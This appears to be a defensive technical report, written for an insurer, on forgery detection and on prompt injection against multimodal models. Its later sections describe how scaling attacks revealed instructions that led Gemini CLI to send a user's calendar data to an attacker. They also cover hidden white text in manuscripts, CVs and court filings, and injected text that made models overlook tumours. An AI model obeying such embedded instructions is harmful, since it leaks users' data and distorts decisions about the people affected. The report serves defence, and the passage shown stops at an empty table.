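FakeShield receives an image and a question about whether it shows signs of manipulation. A small classifier predicts the type of editing (Photoshop-style, AI editing or an altered face) and adds this prediction to the question as a sentence. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5 then writes a verdict, a description of the edited area and a list of reasons. A second language model combines this text with the image tokens to produce a vector, which Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, uses to draw a mask over the edited area. Because the mask depends on the text, it will probably outline the wrong object if the text names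 the wrong one.

On CASIA1+, a standard collection of Photoshop-style edits, FakeShield classified 95% of images correctly and its masks had an IoU of 0.54. On images edited with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, it classified 98% correctly, but the IoU was only 0.18. This may be because the generator re-encodes the whole picture, leaving faint traces everywhere that reveal an edit but not its location.

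FakeShield's explanations deserve less trust than its verdicts. It learned from reference explanations written by GPT-4o, which was given the correct mask for each edited picture and a list of flaws typical of that type of editing, so it only had to supply reasons for a known answer. Xu and colleagues then scored FakeShield's explanations by how closely they resembled GPT-4o's. On one collection, FakeShield scored 0.89 and the next best model 0.65. GPT-4o itself scored only 0.58 there without the mask. A high score shows that FakeShield writes like the reference texts, but it is not evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

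FakeShield's showcase example illustrates the problem. The image shows a crowd with three fighter jets added to the sky, and FakeShield correctly identifies the jets as an edit. One of the reasons in its output is that the jets cast no shadows on the ground, but a photograph of a real flypast would seldom show shadows either.

Image size is another limitation. At LLaVA-1.5's usual input size, each pixel would represent a 12-by-12 square of the claimant's photograph, so little sensor noise or compression history can survive. This may be why recompression hardly affects FakeShield, whose IoU on CASIA1+ falls only from 0.54 to 0.50 at JPEG quality 70. When a detector of this kind flags an edge as unnatural, the adjuster should treat that as a suggestion of where to look in the full-size file.

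Newer systems have reduced these weaknesses but not removed them. *TextShield-R1* (2026) still describes multimodal models as poor at finding fine traces and locating altered text. *DocShield* (2026) uses larger inputs, 1,344 by 896 pixels, and takes about 35 seconds to process a high-resolution image. It reached an F1 score of 79.8% on a collection of altered signs and shopfronts, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o, but it also measures its explanations by their similarity to reference texts. Another approach gives the multimodal model the output of a pixel-level detector. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) describes a competition entry that combined the two with text recognition, because pixel-level detectors flag visual edits well but cannot recognise a change that only affects the meaning.

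### From the laboratory to real files

Detectors can now locate many AI edits under laboratory conditions. *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification* (2026) reports an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.778 on four collections of generated edits, whose generators include several versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux.1. Edits made with commercial editors are harder to locate. In *PromptForge-350k* (2026), which covers edits made from written requests, the best method averaged 0.62 and performed worst on edits from Google's Nano-Banana.

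The same paper suggests that older detectors such as TruFor and MVSS-Net struggle because they deliberately suppress what a picture shows to concentrate on low-level traces. This helps with pasted material, but the best clue to an AI edit may be an object that doesn't fit the scene. *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) found that MVSS-Net remained inadequate on AI edits even after fine-tuning on them. *GIFTBench* (2026) found that a detector's success on new material varies with the source of the edit, the kind of object and the operation. An insurer should therefore ask a vendor for results on damaged cars, since a good average over mixed photographs may not apply to them.

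Social media and messaging apps cause a separate problem by recompressing images. *CBDiff* (2025) tested four detectors on edited images that had passed through Facebook, Weibo, WeChat and WhatsApp. CAT-Net, which depends on compression history, lost most of its accuracy on one collection when the images came through WeChat. On Columbia, another collection, its F1 score was only somewhat lower after WeChat (0.848) than after Facebook (0.918), so the loss of accuracy depends on the images as well as the platform.

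The insurer also has to check invoices, where a fraudster may need to change only one number. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two commercial AI editors to alter one field in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. The altered area typically covered 0.9% of the image. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.509, and the specialised detectors scored far below their earlier results.

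| Detector | Easier test | Harder test | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | CASIAv1 images after Facebook | The same images after WeChat | F1 for location | 0.633 to 0.139 | *CBDiff* |
| TruFor | NIST16 photographs | AI-edited receipts and forms | AUC | 0.96 to 0.751 | Wu and colleagues |
| DocTamper | Its own test documents | AI-edited receipts and forms | AUC | 0.98 to 0.563 | Wu and colleagues |
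| DocTamper | Its own test documents | AI-edited receipts and forms | IoU | 0.71 to 0.020 | Wu and colleagues |

The TruFor row combines two changes, from photographs to documents and from older editing methods to AI, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to AI.

*DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight document collections that predate AI editing. The detectors often gave altered pixels higher scores than genuine ones, with AUC values of 0.76 or more, yet their F1 scores were close to zero. The cause was the standard threshold, which marks a pixel as edited if its score exceeds 0.5. Developers had tuned the detectors on photographs in which 10–30% of the pixels were edited. In the documents the share was only 0.27–4.17%, and the scores of altered pixels seldom reached 0.5. Choosing a new threshold with ten images from the same collection achieved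 39–55% of the F1 gain possible with the best threshold. An insurer that buys such a detector should therefore set the threshold using samples of its own invoices.

Newer methods still struggle to detect careful forgeries. *Find it again* (2023) is a collection of 988 scanned receipts, 163 of which contain realistic fraudulent changes. *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (2026) reports that its new detector raises F1 on this collection from 0.255 to only 0.307.

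### Invented receipts and human reviewers

A fraudster can also generate a whole receipt. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, showed 935 generated receipts and 300 real ones to five multimodal models. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved the highest F1 score, 0.975. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 2.3% of the real receipts, while Grok 4 flagged 90.3%. Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. F1 scores run high on this dataset because three-quarters of the receipts were fake, so flagging every receipt would have scored 0.86. The fakes were also PNG files and the real receipts JPEGs, so the models may have partly responded to compression traces.

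The models relied mainly on arithmetic errors, because the image generator often produced subtotals that didn't match the items. The insurer can check the sums with ordinary software once it has extracted the figures. A mismatch is a concrete reason to query an invoice, although honest garages make mistakes too. A correct total is only weak evidence that the invoice is genuine, because a forger can work out the sums beforehand.

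People are bad at telling real receipts from fake ones. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, participants called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3% of cases, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Newer generators make the task harder. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test with more than 3,000 documents forged with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, in which people identified the fakes 50.1% of the time. The detectors TruFor and DocTamper scored 0.599 and 0.585, and GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that its later detector copes with this generator, but the claim needs independent testing.

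Experienced reviewers may be overconfident. One contributor to *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, says, "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me," but reviewers who have been fooled usually don't know it. The guidance sensibly recommends combining automated checks with people who have time to question a claim.

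*AIForge-Doc*, *DOCFORGE-BENCH* and *GPT4o-Receipt* share a corresponding author who works for Scam AI, a company that builds fraud detectors and benefits if existing tools look weak. But the company releases its forged receipts and documents to researchers, who can repeat the tests.

### Altered video

Claimants may also send dashcam recordings. For *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) made five altered versions of each of 3,487 videos, or 17,435 clips in total. Each version changed one second in the middle of the video, which was removed, covered with a black rectangle, turned upside down, repeated or replaced with footage from another video. They then asked 45 multimodal models whether each video showed signs of tampering. Overall F1 scores ranged from under 0.2 to over 0.8, and larger models were not reliably better.

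Models in the middle of the range had particular trouble with removed and replaced segments. The question listed blackouts and rotated, repeated or swapped frames, but not missing ones, which may have made removals harder to find. Even a one-second removal can matter, since it could cut the collision out of a dashcam recording.

### Microsoft's case for detectors as a complement

In their Microsoft study, Young and colleagues treat AI detectors as a last resort for media without usable provenance, and as the main defence against open-source generators that don't mark their output. They suggest that proprietary detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on images from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them, but call this figure speculative. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70%. They also note that images with a generated region are harder to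 detect than some other AI-generated media, which is a problem for insurers checking photos for added dents.

As a detector becomes more reliable, people trust it more, so each remaining mistake can do more harm. An insurance adjuster who has seen a detector work well for months may approve a forged invoice because the detector didn't flag it.

An attacker who can see a detector's answers can keep altering a picture until it passes. In Microsoft's experiments, attacks of this general type succeeded 41% of the time before the team retrained the detector on the attack images, and 2% afterward. Young and colleagues recommend giving only trusted partners access to a detector, limiting the number of queries and withholding confidence scores. The insurer should likewise withhold scores from claimants and limit how many times they can resubmit pictures.

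In a reversal attack, someone runs a genuine photograph through a generator to make a near copy, then uses the detector's correct verdict on the copy to discredit the original. The study concludes that only a digital signature on the original reliably protects against such claims.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1% of claim photographs are edited, and that a detector catches 90% of these with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 photographs, 100 are edited and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 495. The share of alarms that are correct is

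90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%.

More than five out of six alarms are therefore for unedited photographs. If the detector's false positive rate were 1%, about 48% of its alarms would be correct. If the insurer instead used the original detector only on a group of claims in which 10% of photographs were edited, about 67% of alarms would be correct.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it had the same error rates, it would also flag 81 of the 90 edited photographs and about 25 of the 495 sound ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two detectors that examine the same recompressed file are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, and the insurer will often learn more by obtaining new evidence.

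The original file is the easiest thing to ask for, and the insurer should request it whenever a flagged picture is a screenshot or came through a messaging app. The original may contain a manifest, and it may show that compression caused the flag. Some honest claimants won't have it, for example because a friend took the photograph and sent them a copy.

A second photograph is more useful when the mask covers the damage itself or the original is unavailable. The claimant can take it in the insurer's app, from another angle and with the number plate in view, so a forger would have to produce a second picture that agrees with the first. If the car has already been repaired, the garage may have photographs from before the work. For a suspicious invoice, another photograph of the paper adds little, because anyone can print an altered invoice. The insurer can instead use contact details it already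 has to ask the garage for its own copy, but this won't expose a garage that inflated the bill itself.

A human examiner is worth the cost when the evidence still conflicts, the sum is large, or the insurer is considering refusing the claim because of the picture. The examiner should have forensic training and access to the original files and the detector's mask, since an adjuster's impression of a receipt may be little better than a guess.

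None of these steps helps with edits that the detector misses. In the example, 10 of the 9,415 photographs it passes are edited, so a spot check would have to cover about 940 of them to find one. To measure how many edits the detector misses, the insurer has to test it on pictures whose editing history is already known.

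## Making sure the model receives what the reviewer saw

A photograph can pass every check on the original file and still reach the assistant in a different form. The adjuster and a content filter on the insurer's server may both examine the full-size picture, while the assistant works from a much smaller copy. The two versions of the invoice can differ even more, because the adjuster reads a page while the assistant may receive text that software extracted from the PDF. If something important is in only one version, the assistant either misses it or acts on content that nobody reviewed.

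Most of these differences happen by accident during conversion, but an attacker can produce them on purpose. The table lists common ones, each with a rule for the insurer's conversion software.

| Cause | How the versions come to differ | Rule for the converter |
|---|---|---|
| Downscaling | Fine detail disappears, or writing becomes legible that was not legible at full size | Resize once, by area averaging, to a size the model accepts unchanged |
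| Cropping | Cutting a square from the middle of an ordinary phone photograph removes a quarter of its width, and perhaps the dent | Pad the image instead, or record the crop |
| Transparency | A fully transparent pixel still stores a colour, which appears if the software discards the transparency | Lay every image over a white background first |
| Colour conversion | Pure red and a medium green can both turn into the same grey, so red writing on green vanishes | Keep the colours, in one standard colour space |
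| PDF text layer | The stored text differs from the page on screen | Compare the two |
| Faint or tiny text | Software reads type that a person overlooks | Flag text below a set size or contrast |
| File names and metadata | The software adds them to the prompt, while the reviewer looks only at the picture | Use a neutral file name and label other fields as unverified |

### How shrinking changes a picture

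Suppose that software reduces an image from 8 by 8 pixels to 2 by 2, so that each new pixel replaces a 4 by 4 block. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each block, so only four of the original 64 pixels determine the result. If those four are black and the rest are white, a person viewing the original sees a white square with four black specks, but the model receives a black square.

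Area averaging gives each pixel in a block a weight of 1/16, so one black pixel in a white block lowers the new pixel's brightness only from 255 to 239. An attacker would have to blacken the whole block to turn the new pixel black, and anyone looking at the original would notice that.

Two other common methods are bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from 4 old ones, and bicubic interpolation, which uses 16. Both give the old pixels unequal weights. When an image shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, so even the bicubic method ignores most of them unless the software widens the area it samples. Some libraries do this and others don't, so two programs that both offer "bicubic" resizing can produce different pictures.

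Area averaging stops a few pixels from dominating, but it still loses information. A block with eight pixels at brightness 108 and eight at 148 has an average of 128, the same as a plain grey block. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of cancellation to build pairs of visibly different images that reached a model as bit-for-bit identical data. The two images in a pair had opposite correct answers to the same question, so no model could do better than chance on them, however long it reasoned. The construction was possible for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations examined, and averaging over whole blocks did not prevent it. These pairs are artificial and don't indicate how often a real scratch disappears, but they show that once the detail is gone, the assistant needs a larger copy or a close-up, and asking it to look again is useless.

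### Attacks on image scaling

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) first turned this weakness into an attack. They made pictures that looked like sheep at full size and like wolves after resizing. Nearly all the default resizing functions in three popular machine learning frameworks were vulnerable, and so were image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. Baidu's service labelled one of the sheep pictures a grey wolf with 94% confidence. When the paper appeared, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed the problem and were working on fixes, while Microsoft had acknowledged it and was discussing solutions.

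The following year, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) analysed the attacks in *Adversarial Preprocessing* and proposed a defence, which they also tested against adaptive attackers. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the root cause is that scaling algorithms do not process all pixels equally, and area scaling is one remedy. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes the reverse deception, in which people may see restricted content in an image that a machine has marked as harmless.

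In attacks on language models, the hidden picture can contain text. In August 2025, the security consultancy Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes successful attacks on Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking image. Shrinking the image revealed an instruction, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the smaller image, and Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size image instead.

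Google reportedly said that this was not a vulnerability in the default configuration, because a user has to switch off safeguards first. The only source here for that response is a second-hand summary by AllMind AI, a financial news service, so it needs caution. Trail of Bits did rely on a setting that approved every tool call automatically, but that setting came with the default configuration of Zapier, the service it had connected to Gemini CLI. Google's response also addresses the theft of data, not the mismatch between the two images. A company that uses such a product should test how the product resizes images before assuming that anything has changed.

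Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads and not downscaling images. If a system must transform an image, it recommends showing the user a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. It advises against simply choosing the least vulnerable downscaling algorithm, and regards explicit confirmation of sensitive tool calls as the strongest protection.

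Later research supports the warning about algorithms. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images of textured scenes, such as foliage and woven fabric, with writing in their broad patterns of light and dark. Averaging removes the texture that hides the writing but leaves the writing. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a model failed to report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after downscaling. The average success rate for four commercial models was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The researchers resized the images before submitting them, so the results describe how models read small images, not how products resize large ones. The results suggest that thumbnails are the main danger. The claimant's photograph, at 912 by 672 pixels,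 is well above the sizes at which this attack worked best, but if an archive search gives the model thumbnails of past claims, those may be small enough.

In a separate test of defences, area averaging, blurring and JPEG compression made almost no difference, but a detector called ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. ScaleGuard reads the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if the small versions consistently contain text that the large one lacks. When the attackers had one round of retraining to evade the detector, it reduced their success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the main test, but with so few images, the true false positive rate could be up to about 4%.

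An attacker who can try more than once may do better. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% for scaling attacks that adjust to the target model's responses, compared with 32.1% for fixed ones. This is a small preprint, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Text that people cannot see

Hiding text in a document takes far less skill than hiding it in a photograph. A PDF stores characters along with instructions for drawing them, and extraction software usually collects the characters whether or not a reader can see them. The hidden text may be white on a white background, one point high, outside the page or in a layer that the PDF viewer doesn't display.

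Some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts to influence reviewers who pass them to a language model. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with concealed requests for favourable reviews. Lin treats this number as a lower bound, because an author could include such text in a confidential submission and remove it before posting the paper. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break rules against using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, since a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

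The best evidence on how common hidden text is comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that now uses the paper's detectors. The detectors flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. In the dataset with the longest history, the share was 0.6–0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Applicants were evidently hiding text for keyword searches to find before language models became common.

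More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions, only hidden lists of skills, invented experience or wording from the job advertisement. A filter that looks for commands will miss this material, because the same words would be unremarkable in visible text. In a test with 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text, two general injection detectors found only 5 and 7 of them. A third found 87, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), experiments have found that hidden self-promotion improves a candidate's ranking when applicants are similar and few others do it. In an insurance claim, the equivalent would be an invisible line in the invoice that lists an extra repair or attributes the damage to hail.

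Hidden text can easily escape a careful reader, as a court case from August 2026 shows. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit over health records, put tiny white text in his filings that asked any AI model to side with him. Koebler (2026) reported the case for the news site 404 Media in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that a court employee noticed the text only because the spacing differed from that in Elliott's earlier filings.

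The court doesn't use AI to review filings, and the judge had denied the motion after reading it on paper. He still held that the attempt itself deserved a sanction, and withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* notes that the judge cited a Brazilian labour court, which had sanctioned lawyers in May 2026 for similar text aimed at its own AI tool.

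Models respond to hidden text inconsistently. When 404 Media tried Elliott's instructions, ChatGPT detected and ignored them. But Search Engine Journal described a study of 100 papers in which hidden text steered reviews in the author's favour more than 98% of the time. Finding the text before any model reads it is safer.

### Comparing the stored text with the page

Lin recommends a test that doesn't depend on the content of the hidden text. Software extracts the stored text, separately renders the page as an image, and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on that image. Words found only in the stored text are probably invisible to a reader.

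The test also catches altered fonts, which rules about colour and size would miss. Xiao and colleagues mention work from 2017 in which altered font files made a PDF display one text and store another. Every character is visible, but the words recognised from the page differ from the stored ones. Many scanners put an invisible layer of recognised text behind the page image to make the document searchable. A rule against all invisible text would flag these legitimate scans, but the test passes them as long as the layer matches the page.

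Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to find hidden text in CVs. The first uses simple rules to flag pieces of text that are smaller than 4 points, are close in colour to the background, or leave almost no ink on the rendered page. A language model then judges only the flagged text. The second is closer to Lin's test, but uses a multimodal model to compare the page images with the full stored text.

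| Method | Share of alarms that were correct | Average time per CV | Average cost per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, then a language model | 86.1% | 1.35 seconds | $0.0001 |
| Page images against stored text | 92.7% | 24.82 seconds | $0.0134 |

The researchers checked 100 of the 517 CVs that both methods had flagged, and all 100 contained hidden text. Alarms from the rules alone were correct 60% of the time, and alarms from the comparison alone were correct 48% of the time. Decorative text and fragments of watermarks triggered false alarms from the rules, while the multimodal model sometimes reported visible text as missing. An insurer could run the faster rules on every invoice and keep the slower comparison for flagged invoices and large claims.

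The number of cases both methods miss is less certain. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 CVs chosen at random from the 61,151 that both methods had passed and found nothing hidden. But that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 1,800 of those CVs, which is more than twice the number of genuine cases the methods found in the full set.

The comparison can still miss hidden text, because OCR can read pale or tiny type that a person would overlook. The stored and recognised texts then agree. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, Elliott himself made a similar observation, that filing on paper would not keep out light grey text because the court scans the paper. The insurer therefore needs limits on type size and contrast as well as the comparison.

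### One canonical copy

The insurer can avoid most of these mismatches by making one canonical copy of each item and sending only that copy to the model. The converter makes the copy from the stored original, after the provenance and forensic checks. For a photograph, it applies the rotation recorded in the file and the rules in the first table, then saves the result without further compression.

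The copy must have a size that the model's own software won't change again. With Gemma's formula and a budget of 280 tokens, a photograph of 912 by 672 pixels is scaled by a factor of about 1.03. The sides become roughly 936 and 689 pixels, and rounding down to multiples of 48 returns them to 912 and 672. The insurer can therefore shrink photographs to this size itself, by area averaging, and Gemma's bicubic step won't alter them. This is more practical than Trail of Bits' first recommendation, since an insurer can hardly refuse ordinary phone photographs. If another company hosts the model, the insurer should ask it which sizes pass through unchanged.

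For a PDF, the converter renders each page at a fixed resolution and gives the model that image, the recognised text or both. It uses the stored text only for comparison. Another approach is to delete suspicious text and keep the rest. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a system that strips white text, zero-size type and invisible characters from manuscripts, clears author details and comments from the file, and produces a single plain-text version with a log of what it removed. This preserves the exact wording of honest documents but leaves in anything its rules don't anticipate. Working from the rendered page excludes text that leaves no mark on the page, but it can introduce recognition errors.

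Every later check, including content filters and searches for injected instructions, should use the canonical copy. The insurer should also run OCR on a full-size version of each photograph. If writing appears only in the smaller copy, the converter should stop the claim and alert a person. This applies ScaleGuard's principle with two versions instead of ten.

The report should show the canonical copy beside the assistant's findings, with the original one click away, so that the adjuster can judge how clear a scratch or an invoice was at the canonical copy's size.

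The converter should log a hash of the original, its own version and settings, and a hash of the copy in one entry linking the two files. Cakiroglu and colleagues set a good example by hashing everything the preprocessing software produces, including the pixels, dimensions and number format of the image data. The log should also cover the text that accompanies the image in the prompt, including the file name. If a claimant disputes a decision months later, the insurer can then show exactly what the assistant received and repeat the conversion from the original.

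### Lost detail and false alarms

At Gemma's 280-token setting, an A4 invoice is 672 pixels wide, or about 81 pixels per inch, and ten-point type is only about 11 pixels high. The 1,120-token setting doubles the resolution and the type height but uses four times as many image tokens. Another option is to send a close-up of the totals or the dent as a second canonical image, with its own log entry.

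OCR errors also create work, particularly in the fields that matter most. Suppose the software reads 99.5% of characters correctly and an invoice has ten important fields of eight characters each. If errors are independent, the chance of reading all 80 characters correctly is

0.995⁸⁰ = 67%.

About a third of honest invoices would then show at least one mismatch. With 99.9% accuracy, the share would fall to 8%. The insurer can't just ignore small differences, because changing a 1 to a 7 in the total is one too. A sensible rule is to tolerate scattered errors in ordinary text, flag any run of several missing words, and reread any mismatched amount, date or account number at higher resolution. If the mismatch persists, a person can settle it in a few seconds by looking at that part of the page.

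## Keeping instructions in images from steering the model

A faithful copy of an invoice still contains any instructions the garage wrote on it. The assistant may obey a line that the adjuster would ignore, even when both see the same page. Visual prompt injection takes several forms, and a check that catches one can miss another.

### Readable text, pop-ups and pixel changes

The simplest form of embedded instruction is readable text, such as a notice on a wall, a line at the foot of an invoice, or pale type that few people would notice. OCR can usually recover this text, so a filter can check it before the image reaches the model.

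Deceptive interface elements target agents, models that operate software on someone's behalf. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant visit a parts supplier's website to look up the price of a car door, and a pop-up there asks it to sign in again. The danger is the button's destination, which is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. OCR can extract the pop-up's text correctly without revealing anything suspicious, because many honest sites show the same message. A useful check has to examine the destination or whether signing in is relevant to looking up the price.

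In a pixel-change attack, the attacker computes small adjustments to a picture's colours that push the model towards a chosen action, while people see an ordinary product photograph. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that these attacks often rely on access to the target model's internals or on a substitute model, so they take more skill than typing a sentence. OCR can't detect them because the changes contain no legible text, so a check has to examine the picture's statistics or the model's behaviour. Resizing the picture may disturb the changes, but it isn't dependable, because at least one attack, WebInject, accounts for how a browser renders the page.

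### Injected text in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether injected text could make a model overlook cancer in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They used images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible tumours, with three images of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and complete a structured template.

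The team put the injected instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. For instructions in images, they tried large high-contrast, low-contrast and tiny text. They made 594 attacks on four models. They had also planned to test Gemini 1.5, but its safeguards blocked radiology images.

| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed under attack | Attack success rate |
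|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is roughly the increase in missed tumours, so it excludes tumours that the model would have missed anyway. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text worked about as well as conspicuous text. Low-contrast text was less effective on the two Claude models, possibly because they had more trouble reading it.

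Clusmann and colleagues also tried three defences: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model review the first one's answer, and combining the two. Only the ethical instruction clearly helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8%. The reviewing model received the same image, so the same text could mislead it too. The insurer would face the same risk if it asked a second copy of its assistant to approve the first one's report.

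The study covers few patients, and its models date from 2024. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested somewhat newer models on 100 surgical video clips. When false text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text made to look like device information misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as an obvious overlay did. An adjuster might similarly miss an injected line that resembled a camera's date stamp.

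Asking the models to reason step by step was not a reliable defence. On clips with visible bleeding, it raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The models were already making errors in the intermediate steps, such as judging how the blood flowed. An adjuster therefore can't rely on the assistant's explanation to expose an injection, because the explanation may contain errors that support the wrong conclusion.

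### How models from 2026 perform

Some newer models are much more resistant, at least in general tests of prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic also ran these tests with its own software and protections around the model.

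An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The second figure is more relevant to instructions in images, because agents that operate graphical interfaces typically work from screenshots.

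OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when someone types the attack into the chat and higher ones when it comes through tools or outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores for a later model as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. Cross writes for a minor outlet, so a buyer should confirm the figures with OpenAI. If the figures are right, indirect attacks, such as one placed in an invoice, succeed hundreds of times as often as direct ones.

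Attack success rates vary widely between models in independent tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, gives success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse, which matters to an insurer that wants to keep claims on its own servers.

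Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has full editorial control. It also does private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection. But the published summaries don't give separate results for images, so the insurer can't use these figures to work out how often an instruction in a photograph would succeed.

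DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security software, claims that images remain a blind spot. Its July announcement describes an attack called InkJect, in which a coding assistant read an image from a public repository and then added an administrator login that the developer hadn't requested. DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible, but gives no success rates. The company also claims that distorted text got past OCR scanners while the models could still read it. This is plausible, since developers train models to read text in all kinds of photographs, but the announcement doesn't include how often it happens. DeepKeep also says there was little more than one academic paper on the subject, which is hard to accept because Clusmann's group had published 17 months earlier and several other teams had published attacks by then.

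### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A garage that normally sends the insurer 100 invoices a year could make that many attempts without sending any extra invoices.

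Real attempts are not independent, because a model may resist every attack in one situation and fail after only a few in another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for up to 100 attempts. The table compares these and the earlier figures with the formula's predictions.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured | Source |
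|---|---|---|---|---|---|
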